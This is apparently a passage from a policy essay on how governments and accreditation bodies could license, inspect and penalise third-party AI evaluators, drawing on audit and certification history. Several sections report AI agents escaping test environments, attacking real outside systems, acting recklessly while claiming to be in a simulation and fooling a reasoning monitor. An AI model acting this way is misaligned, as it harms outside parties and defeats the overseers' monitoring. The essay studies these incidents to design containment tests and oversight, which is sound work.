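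The competence criteria require expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in testing models. Appendix 3.4 suggests qualifications for evaluation teams: a doctorate, recognized publications or equivalent experience; a published evaluation method of their own that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years of relevant work. A published method is probably the most informative of these, because other researchers can check it. All three are documented evidence, but none measures how many faults a team misses. The evaluator must also have information-security protocols and agree to protect confidential information. The code has no solvency criterion.

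The developer chooses the evaluator and decides whether it is qualified. No licensing body applies these criteria before the work starts. The European Commission's AI Office has been working on more detailed requirements, and the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on them, planned for July.

A developer can do without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, such as one that was on the market before the code came out. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. This avoids unnecessary tests of weaker models, but an outside evaluation is one way to discover such differences, and the developer decides whether to skip it.

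The second exception applies if the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exception makes overly strict criteria more harmful than in other fields. If only three evaluators met a licensing body's requirements and all three were busy, a developer could release its model with no outside evaluation.

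### Independent experts under Article 92

The AI Office can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself, to check compliance or investigate serious risks. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint experts to do this. They must have expertise in AI, be independent of every AI provider and work objectively. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules, which entered into force on August 10.

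The honesty criteria are strict. The Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and looks at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts also declare their interests. As in Gujarat, the organization being examined does not choose its examiner. The Commission selects experts through an open call, from a standing list or from its scientific panel. The panel can have up to 60 members, and the Commission appointed them on June 1, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

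The regulation is less specific about competence. Each call for experts sets its own selection criteria, so the Commission could accept a list of publications or require a practical test. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess their information-security protocols. The rules on experts don't mention insurance or capital.

The Commission may dismiss an expert who loses independence or fails to protect secrets. It may also dismiss an expert if the developer conclusively proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. Poor work that the Commission discovers itself is not a listed ground for dismissal, and developers have little reason to complain about an expert who overlooks faults.

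### Voluntary standards

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author Miles Brundage founded the nonprofit AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Higher levels provide more confidence in an audit's findings. Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, similar to what developers already allow, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The paper recommends Level 1 as the baseline for all frontier AI. It also proposes that audits cover how a company uses models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety.

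The proposal's principles for audits include independence, which concerns honesty, and rigor, which concerns competence. But the levels describe an audit more than an auditor, since the same firm could do a Level 1 audit at one company and a Level 3 audit at another. A licensing body could use the levels to limit what each evaluator may certify. A group that has only tested released models would then have to show further skills before it audited a company's internal safeguards.

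METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has a standard policy of taking no payment for independent assessments. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no fee for investigating the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They also acknowledge that METR relies on good relations with companies, and that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A ban on fees would not have removed that pressure. A licensing body could require every evaluator to disclose such support and pressures, which would at least help readers judge a report.

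Governments and developers have written standards too. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). This is the new name of the network of government institutes that ran the joint testing exercises. UK AISI expects the guidance to make different evaluators' results easier to compare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes practices that the company now asks outside organizations to commit to if they test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards.

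| Scheme | Honesty | Competence | Solvency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No dependence on the developer or control by it | Expertise, experience and information security | Nothing |
| Article 92 experts | Independence from every provider; declared interests | Expertise in AI and information security | Nothing |
| METR's policy | No payment, though free computing is allowed | Not its subject | Not its subject |
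| Anthropic's practices for testers | Nothing | Safe test environments and live monitoring | Nothing |

### Access to the model

A license can show that an evaluator is able to find faults, but the evaluator also needs enough access to the AI system to find them. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, outside auditors typically get only the interface available to any customer and rarely see training data, code or documentation. Each additional kind of access helps answer a different question.

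| Access to | Helps the evaluator find out |
|---|---|
| The released model | How it responds to ordinary users |
| A version with the fewest safeguards | What it could do if the safeguards failed |
| Its written reasoning and internal activity | Whether it recognized the test |
| Records of use inside the company | How its agents behaved in real work |
| Training records | What caused a fault |

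The code of practice requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate access, information, computing and time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission demand any access that the developer's own employees have, and a refusal can lead to a fine. The American state licensing schemes described earlier give states no such power.

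METR's report shows that limited access can lead a competent team to wrong conclusions. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and for the final visit they received a set of 1,196 that partly overlapped the first. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their account after each return visit. For example, they thought a recurring word in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have published a less accurate report.

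OpenAI also set the investigation's scope, which excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether safeguards worked and how far the security breach went. The investigators couldn't question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

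The team had little time and many long transcripts, so it left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. The agents made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and the team could not rule out that the agents had misled it. A licensing body should therefore ask evaluators which models they use as tools. It could also require them to repeat a sample of the analysis by hand or with another company's model.

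Investigators with more time can reach a different conclusion. In late July, a week after it began reviewing its records, Anthropic attributed its models' attacks mainly to operational failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the episodes with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity, and it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing the task and had acted recklessly. An outside evaluator with a week and an ordinary customer's access could not have done this work. METR's agreement to investigate the same incidents initially runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

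A licensing body can't force a developer to open its records unless the law lets it, but it can forbid license holders to certify anything they lacked the access to check. It can also require each certificate to state what access and how much time the evaluator had. An evaluator that saw only the released model could then report how that model answered users, but could not vouch for the agents the company uses internally.

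### Containing models during tests

An evaluator of frontier models can cause harm even before it issues a certificate. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, the earliest in January 2026. One partner, Irregular, had built all the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

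AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure what the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only the vigilance of outsiders prevented it. AISI had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran.

At least four licensing schemes or sets of evaluator criteria mention security. Article 31 of the AI Act requires it of notified bodies, the code of practice and the Article 92 rules require information-security protocols, and SB 813 makes cybersecurity lapses relevant to suspension. An evaluator could satisfy these clauses by protecting a developer's secrets. None explicitly requires an evaluator to show that it can stop a model under test from reaching other people's computers. The code of practice requires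 developers to secure evaluations and isolate their models, but Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that an outside partner had built.

Rules that protect a test's independence, secrecy and integrity can also remove a safeguard. The code forbids developers to store or analyze records of outside test runs without the evaluator's permission, and the Commission can make a developer switch off logging. But Anthropic discovered the four incidents by searching its own records. If a developer may not watch a test, the evaluator's monitoring must be good enough on its own. The evaluator could also let the developer run an automatic alarm that doesn't reveal the questions.

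### How to test containment

A licensing body's staff could watch an applicant prepare and run a test, using Anthropic's practices as a checklist. Before a run, the evaluator confirms that the environment is isolated, looks for weaknesses in it under close supervision and checks that the task is solvable. The instructions state which systems are in scope. During the run, a monitor follows the model's actions and network traffic, ends the exercise if the model goes out of scope and alerts a person. The staff should also ask who is responsible for checking each connection, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access.

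Watching a few runs is unlikely to reveal rare failures. If observers had picked ten of AISI's 122 runs at random, they would have had about a 41% chance of seeing none of the ten bad ones. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006. To measure containment, the body would have to plant failures, as it would plant faults in a model. The test could have three parts:

1. **Inspection.** The applicant examines 20 test environments, ten of them sound and ten with a known weakness, such as an unintended connection, a gap in monitoring or an impossible task. The body counts missed weaknesses and false alarms.
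2. **Stopping a run.** A harmless program tries to contact dummy "outside" machines that belong to the licensing body, all within a closed network. The body records whether the applicant stops it, and how quickly.
3. **Searching records.** The applicant looks for a known number of planted incidents in a large set of transcripts.

The body should start timing at the first forbidden action. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm, but the agents' unsanctioned behavior had begun about three days earlier. The third part matters because searching is a skill in itself. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

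The body should also measure how well inspection and monitoring work together. An applicant that misses 5% of weaknesses on inspection and 10% of forbidden actions during a run would let through only 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10) if the two kinds of failure were unrelated, but they may be related. Anthropic tested one type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. An evaluator who wrongly believes that an environment is sealed could similarly dismiss an alarm.

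This test would not guarantee containment. A harmless program is less inventive than a frontier model, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied that attack think better security controls alone won't prevent similar ones. But open connections and missing monitors played a large part in the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, and an applicant can learn to find those. A licensing body could reasonably bar anyone who fails the test from running dangerous cybersecurity exercises, while still letting them do other work.

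Containment also affects solvency. In one of Anthropic's incidents, 15 outside systems ran harmful software that the model had published. Their owners had never relied on a certificate, so insurance for mistakes in reports might not cover their losses. An evaluator that runs such tests should have insurance that expressly covers damage to outsiders during testing.

### Government institutes or private evaluators

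Some of these problems would be smaller if only government institutes tested frontier models. Judging whether a model would help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon can require classified knowledge, which a government can't share with every qualified firm. A public institute doesn't need a developer's fees, and a law can give it access that the developer would refuse to give a private group. Fewer organizations would also hold versions of dangerous models without the usual safeguards.

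The record on containment gives this case limited support. AISI's security team noticed the unsanctioned behavior within about three days, while the January 2026 incident in the privately built environments wasn't discovered until August. But AISI, a government institute with expert staff, still ran the tests without suitable monitoring. These cases are too few to show which kind of organization is safer, but they show that publicly owned evaluators need a containment test too.

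Government institutes face pressures too. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed, or wants to use their models itself, may not welcome a damaging report. Many institutes also lack the Commission's legal powers. AISI can switch off developers' filters because they treat it as a trusted testing partner, so it also has to protect its relationship with them. A government monopoly on evaluation would leave nobody outside government to notice its mistakes. AISI planned to have METR review its incident, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which Britain belongs, calls third-party evaluators crucial.

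The case for a government monopoly is therefore convincing only for tests that depend on classified information. A state agency such as California's, which can't supply that information, could exclude those tests from its licenses and leave them to national institutes. For other tests, public and private evaluators should meet the same requirements. Someone outside a public institute's own government should grade its containment test, since a licensing body might find it awkward to fail part of the government it belongs to.

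## Checking licensed evaluators and withdrawing licenses

An evaluator can stop deserving its license within a year. Its best testers may leave, a new owner may cut the time for each test, or its methods may stop working on newer models. The licensing body needs a way to notice such changes and the power to act on them.

### Grounds for losing a license

The schemes differ most on outdated methods and on harm from a certified system.

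| Scheme | Misstatement | Conflict of interest | Outdated methods | Harm from a certified system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Yes | No | No | Only an unpaid court judgment |
| ISO accreditation | Yes, if deliberate | Yes, as a breach of the standard | Yes, if the certifier is no longer competent | No |
| EU notified bodies | Yes, as a breach of integrity | Yes | Yes, if the body is no longer competent | No |
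| California SB 813 | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| California AB 1405 | Indirectly | Yes | Partly, through the duty to follow recognized standards | No |
| Connecticut | Yes, if its process is misleading | Yes | Yes, if its process is ineffective | Yes, if its methods were materially deficient |
| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | Yes, if its plan is misleading | Yes | Yes | Yes |

California considered broader grounds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes an early draft of SB 813 that let the attorney general revoke an evaluator's designation if new technology had made its methods obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The enacted version of SB 813 includes neither ground. The agency could still treat obsolete methods as a failure to follow appropriate standards if it keeps those standards up to date.

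The draft also ended every designation after three years, but the enacted law sets no term. Without a fixed term, evaluators don't have to reapply and show that they still qualify. The agency instead has to show that an evaluator no longer qualifies, which takes more of the agency's time. The agency could add an expiry date to its criteria, although an evaluator might challenge the agency's power to do so.

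AB 1405 also lost a clause that forbade auditors to knowingly make a material misrepresentation in an audit report. The clause was in the July 2025 version but is not in the enacted text, which CalMatters carries, though a false report would still breach the auditor's duty to report its findings objectively. An auditor given the chance to correct a violation before removal can easily supply a missing document, but it is less clear how it would correct a false pass that buyers have relied on for a year.

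The agency's power to investigate under AB 1405 begins "upon receiving a report alleging a violation". The act does not mention routine inspections, so the agency would probably need to adopt a regulation before it could examine auditors nobody had complained about. Neither California law specifies what happens to existing certificates when an evaluator loses its status.

### Revoking a license after harm

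Ohio's bill would make revocation almost automatic after certain kinds of harm. This rule is useful because a licensing body can apply it without understanding the evaluator's methods, and because injured people have strong reasons to report what happened. It also means that an evaluator with an impressive plan can still lose its license if the plan doesn't work.

But serious harm is rare even when certificates are bad. Suppose each false pass has a 1% chance of causing serious harm within a year that someone traces back to the certificate. An evaluator that issues ten false passes a year then has about a 10% chance of losing its license that year (1 − 0.99¹⁰). On average, it would keep its license for about a decade.

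The rule also penalizes size. Suppose one evaluator issues 1,000 certificates a year and 1% are false passes, while another issues 20 and half are false passes. Both issue ten false passes, so they have the same 10% chance of losing their licenses, although the first is far more reliable.

An evaluator that could lose its license over one death would have a reason to avoid dangerous work. It might refuse to examine a hospital's system for sorting emergency patients and certify restaurant chatbots instead. In a voluntary scheme, the hospital system might go unevaluated, or the work might go to a firm with little business to lose. After an accident, the evaluator would also have a strong motive to deny that the system it certified was the cause.

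Connecticut's rule handles this better, because harm counts against an evaluator only if its methods were materially deficient. A licensing body could also re-examine ten of the evaluator's other certificates after each serious harm. If half of an evaluator's certificates are false passes and a re-examination catches 80% of faults, the chance of catching at least one is over 99%. For the large evaluator, with 1% false passes, the chance is about 8%. The re-examinations would therefore distinguish the two evaluators much better than the accident did.

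This only works if the licensing body hears about the harm. Developers and evaluators would need to report serious incidents involving certified systems, since an injured person may not know that a certificate exists.

### Inspections of American accountants

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and most other firms every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinions.

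DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied how audit firms responded to criticism, looking at their audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. Like audits against ISO/IEC 42001, these examine how an organization works and not only what it produces. An auditor that finds a serious weakness must issue an adverse opinion, which can annoy the client and may get the auditor dismissed.

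Every American audit firm with listed clients faces inspection, so the researchers had no uninspected American firms for comparison. Instead, they tested whether a firm issued more adverse opinions after the PCAOB found faulty work on internal controls in a larger share of its inspected audits. They adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. The data cover fiscal years 2010 to 2013.

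Firms whose audits inspectors faulted more often were also more likely to give clients adverse opinions. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% for a firm at the 10th percentile for faulty audits and 5.2% for a firm at the 90th.

Auditors might have issued these verdicts just to look strict. DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt this:

- The additional adverse opinions went disproportionately to companies whose accounts contained material errors at the time.
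- Inspectors criticized missing tests and poor judgments about known weaknesses. They never criticized a firm for failing to issue an adverse opinion, so issuing more of them would not have satisfied the inspectors.
- Fees rose at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, which suggests that the auditors did more work. Fees did not rise significantly at the smaller firms, perhaps because their clients refused to pay for more.

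The study can't rule out every other explanation, because the PCAOB does not choose audits at random and firms with bad reports may have had other reasons to change. Evidence on other kinds of audit work is mixed. Research on foreign auditors has also linked PCAOB inspections to better audits. But DeFond and Lennox cite a study of smaller American firms that found no significant link between inspectors' criticism of a firm's work on clients at risk of failure and the firm's later warnings about such clients. Inspectors rarely raised this fault, so the study may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

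Clients provided little of the pressure on auditors. Earlier research found that American auditors lost little market share after an unfavorable inspection report. Bad results did affect auditors' pay and promotion, and the PCAOB can penalize firms and individuals. A state that publishes inspection reports on AI evaluators shouldn't expect developers to drop evaluators with bad reports, since some developers may prefer them.

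The PCAOB also keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls out of the public report for a year, and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems, so the firm can avoid embarrassment by improving. An AI licensing body might benefit from treating weaknesses in an evaluator's procedures the same way, but it should tell affected buyers about a false pass at once.

### Predictable inspections

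Inspections are less useful when auditors know which audits the inspectors will choose. Large audit firms also inspect their own work. In *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that partners could predict when an inspection would come and which of their audits it would cover, and that their teams concentrated effort on those audits.

*The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that audit teams went back to their earlier level of effort after a good internal inspection rating, but worked harder on the same client after a bad one. The extra work improved the client's financial reporting only where the PCAOB had not found the firm's inspection program deficient. Internal inspections therefore seem to need outside oversight.

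KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of its auditors then reviewed and altered their records for those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million fine in 2019, partly for this. An AI licensing body that chooses certificates for re-examination should draw up the list as late as possible and share it with only a few people. It should also restrict staff from moving directly to the evaluators they inspect.

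### What deficiency rates measure

Regular inspection has not steadily reduced the share of faulty audits. Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* reports that PCAOB inspectors found insufficient evidence in 29% of the audits they reviewed in 2020, 34% in 2021 and 40% in 2022. For the four largest firms, the share rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. In September 2025 the PCAOB's acting chair said that preliminary results for the six largest firms showed a further fall, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

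These figures don't show whether audits got worse and then better, because inspectors may have become stricter or chosen riskier audits. Selecting at least some audits at random would make the years easier to compare.

An audit can be deficient without being a false pass, because the auditor may have collected too little evidence about accounts that happened to be correct. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* states that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led the company to correct its published accounts. The center represents the audit profession and has an interest in making deficiencies sound harmless. Companies also correct only errors that someone has found, so more of the accounts may have been wrong. The distinction still matters for AI, so a licensing body should record separately whether an evaluator skipped a necessary test and whether the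 certified system had a serious fault.

### Joint examinations of medical-device certifiers

The scandal over PIP's breast implants led European governments to re-examine the notified bodies that certify medical devices. Before 2013, a national authority normally assessed its own country's bodies by itself. It could have been reluctant to find fault with a domestic company whose certificates brought in business from abroad.

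Joint examinations began in 2013 as a voluntary practice, and a Commission regulation then made them compulsory for designations. Experts from two other member states and a Commission representative joined the national authority in these examinations. The regulation also required authorities to visit notified bodies with more than 100 clients at least once a year and others at least every 18 months. During these checks, the authorities had to review files on individual devices and watch audits. Also in 2013, the Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every three years.

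The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to about 60 five years later. The examinations may have removed weak certifiers, but the decline includes bodies that merged or chose to leave as well as those that lost their designations. Some may have left because the new rules made a small certification business unprofitable. The decline also doesn't show whether the remaining bodies issued fewer false passes, because nobody re-examined a random sample of devices before and after.

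Stricter designation can create a shortage of qualified evaluators. Only about 20 notified bodies had requalified under the EU's 2017 medical-device regulation when it took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers struggled to get new certificates in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadline for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028. A licensing body that plans to re-examine every evaluator should therefore stagger the examinations, so that developers can still find a qualified evaluator while others await re-examination.

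### Grenfell Tower and the British accreditation service

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels with a flammable plastic core. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products, had issued a certificate for the panels in 2008. The public inquiry concluded in its final report, published in September 2024, that the manufacturer, Arconic, had deliberately concealed how dangerous the panels were in the folded form that builders used on the tower.

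Although Arconic had been dishonest, the inquiry also found that the BBA had been incompetent, had failed to apply its own checks firmly and had been too willing to accommodate its customers. It had not managed the conflict between attracting manufacturers and examining their products rigorously. By the criteria for AI evaluators, the BBA failed on both competence and honesty.

The BBA held accreditation from UKAS throughout, so UKAS had many chances to notice. The inquiry found that UKAS's assessments lacked rigor and relied too much on the candor of the organizations it assessed. When UKAS found failings, it did not always make sure that the organization corrected them. UKAS also accredits certifiers of AI management systems, using the same general method of reading files and watching audits.

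A French laboratory had run fire tests for Arconic and knew the results, but an inspector who saw only the BBA's file could not have learned what Arconic had left out of it. An AI licensing body could reduce this problem by requiring developers to agree, before an evaluation starts, to let it get test records directly from them and from any laboratory they have used. A developer could still deceive the body by destroying its records or denying that a test took place, but the body would be able to catch an evaluator that had never asked for the records.

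The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator assess products and issue certificates itself. In its February 2025 response, the British government rejected that part of the recommendation because it would create a new conflict of interest. The objection has some force, since a regulator that withdraws a certificate it issued has to admit its own mistake. For the same reason, an AI licensing body that re-examines certificates should not also sell them.

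### How many certificates to re-examine

A back-check can reveal false passes long before anyone suffers harm, as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did. How often it does so depends on the number of false passes (n), the share of certificates the licensing body re-examines (s) and the share of faults a re-examination catches (d). If the body picks certificates at random, its chance of catching at least one false pass is:

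P = 1 − (1 − s × d)ⁿ

Suppose an evaluator issues ten false passes a year, and a re-examination catches 80% of faults. If the body re-examines 5% of certificates, each false pass has a 4% chance of discovery (0.05 × 0.80). The chance that all ten go undiscovered is 0.96¹⁰, or 66.5%.

| Share re-examined | Ten false passes a year | One false pass a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33.5% chance of catching at least one | 4% |
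| 10% | 56.6% | 8% |
| 20% | 82.5% | 16% |

Even at the 5% rate, the chance of catching an evaluator with ten false passes a year rises to about 71% after three years. An evaluator with one false pass a year would usually go undetected for much longer. That may be tolerable if the evaluator issues hundreds of certificates, but not if it issues only three.

The body can also target certificates that are more likely to be wrong, such as those from unusually short evaluations, for re-examination. If a false pass is twice as likely as the average certificate to be chosen, re-examining 5% of certificates works as well as re-examining 10% at random. But evaluators would soon learn what gets a certificate chosen, so the body should still choose some at random.

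Re-examinations can be wrong too. Suppose a flawless evaluator issues 100 correct certificates a year, the body re-examines 20 of them, and each re-examination has a 5% chance of reporting a serious fault that doesn't exist. The chance of at least one false report is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the body withdrew a license after a single bad result, most flawless evaluators would lose theirs within a year. Before the body withdraws a license, a second team should confirm the fault, and the evaluator should have a chance to show its records.

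A small firm's license can be worth more than its capital, so the threat of losing it can deter false passes. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the $500,000 bond, that a false pass is worth $200,000 to an evaluator in future work, and that the evaluator loses its license if the false pass is discovered. At a 4% chance of discovery, the evaluator should expect to lose money on a false pass only if its license is worth more than $5 million in future profits. At 16%, the license has to be worth only more than $1.25 million. Checking more certificates therefore has an effect similar to requiring a larger bond, without excluding university groups that have no money to put up.

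The body could start with a lighter penalty than withdrawal, such as re-examining more of the evaluator's work at the evaluator's expense, barring it from one kind of evaluation, or suspending it until it passes a new test. A body whose only penalty would close a company may hesitate to use it, especially when there are few evaluators. Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813 and hoped to become a designated evaluator itself, estimated that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. If the state had four evaluators, withdrawing one license could remove a quarter of its capacity.

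### Staff and money

California's Government Operations Agency estimated that its registry of AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis of AB 1405. The expenses it lists are the website, staff, information technology, and complaint handling and enforcement, but not repeating any evaluations. The estimate is for the July 2025 version of the bill, so the cost of the enacted registry may differ.

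Suppose California's evaluators issue 200 certificates a year, and re-examining one takes two people three weeks, or 240 hours in total. At $200 an hour, each re-examination costs $48,000. Checking 5% of certificates would cost $480,000 a year. Checking 20% would cost $1.92 million, adding about a fifth to two fifths to the estimated cost of the registry. Re-examining certificates for the most advanced models could cost much more.

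The work also requires people who could earn more at an AI developer or an evaluator. The agency could hire universities or other evaluators for individual checks, but a competing evaluator might exaggerate faults to win business. Assigning checks at random and including some certificates the agency has already verified as correct would reduce that risk.

California hasn't funded this. AB 1405 caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the registry and reserves them for that purpose, so they can't pay for designating evaluators under SB 813. SB 813 includes no appropriation or fee. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) described the state's cost of designating evaluators under an earlier version of SB 813 as unknown but potentially significant.

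The California Board of Accountancy warned that overlapping responsibilities for supervising AI auditors could require coordination and raise costs. The Government Operations Agency could at least agree with the board in advance on who will repeat the technical tests when an accountant's AI audit is in doubt.

### Fees and the willingness to withdraw a license

A licensing body funded by evaluators' fees loses income whenever it withdraws a license, which gives it an incentive not to. UKAS has this incentive because it gets most of its income from the organizations it accredits. That could have caused its failures over the BBA, but so could misplaced trust. The incentive is stronger in the United States, where several accreditation bodies compete and a certifier that finds one too strict can apply to another.

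The number of license holders matters as well. With 100 registered auditors, California would need an average fee of $50,000 to $100,000 to cover the estimated cost of its registry. Removing one auditor would cost the registry 1% of its income, which the agency could recover by raising the others' fees slightly. With five license holders, each would provide a fifth of the budget. A flat fee that high would also drive out small research groups, so the legislature would probably have to subsidize the registry or link fees to revenue.

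The PCAOB has a better arrangement, because listed companies and brokers pay for nearly all of its work through a compulsory annual charge, and the audit firms it inspects pay little. Its 2025 budget of about $400 million is also enough to pay for inspections. A state could similarly charge developers for each evaluation. In the example with 200 certificates, a charge of $9,600 per certificate would pay for re-examining 20% of them. The developer should pay when the evaluation starts, whatever the result, because charging only for issued certificates would give the licensing body a reason to prefer evaluators that pass everyone.

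### Who checks the licensing body

The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the PCAOB and approves its budget. The European Commission can overrule a national authority that is lax with notified bodies. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, but this didn't prevent the failures at UKAS.

California has less outside supervision. SB 813 requires the agency to report its working groups' findings to the legislature, but not how many evaluators it refused, re-examined or suspended. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes an earlier plan to give the work to a seven-member commission. Two members would have come from AI businesses, and the attorney general and the president of the Board of Accountancy, or their delegates, would also have had seats. This would have included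 people outside the governor's control, but it would also have given developers votes on the rules for their own evaluators. The enacted law leaves the decisions to an agency that answers to the governor, who may not want to upset an industry that pays a lot of tax in the state.

The agency would be easier to check if it published how many certificates it re-examined, how many false passes it confirmed and what penalties followed. If it confirmed 15 false passes in a year and penalized nobody, legislators could ask why. The state auditor could also test the agency by submitting an application with a forged accreditation certificate, or a complaint about a certificate with a known fault, and recording how the agency responds.
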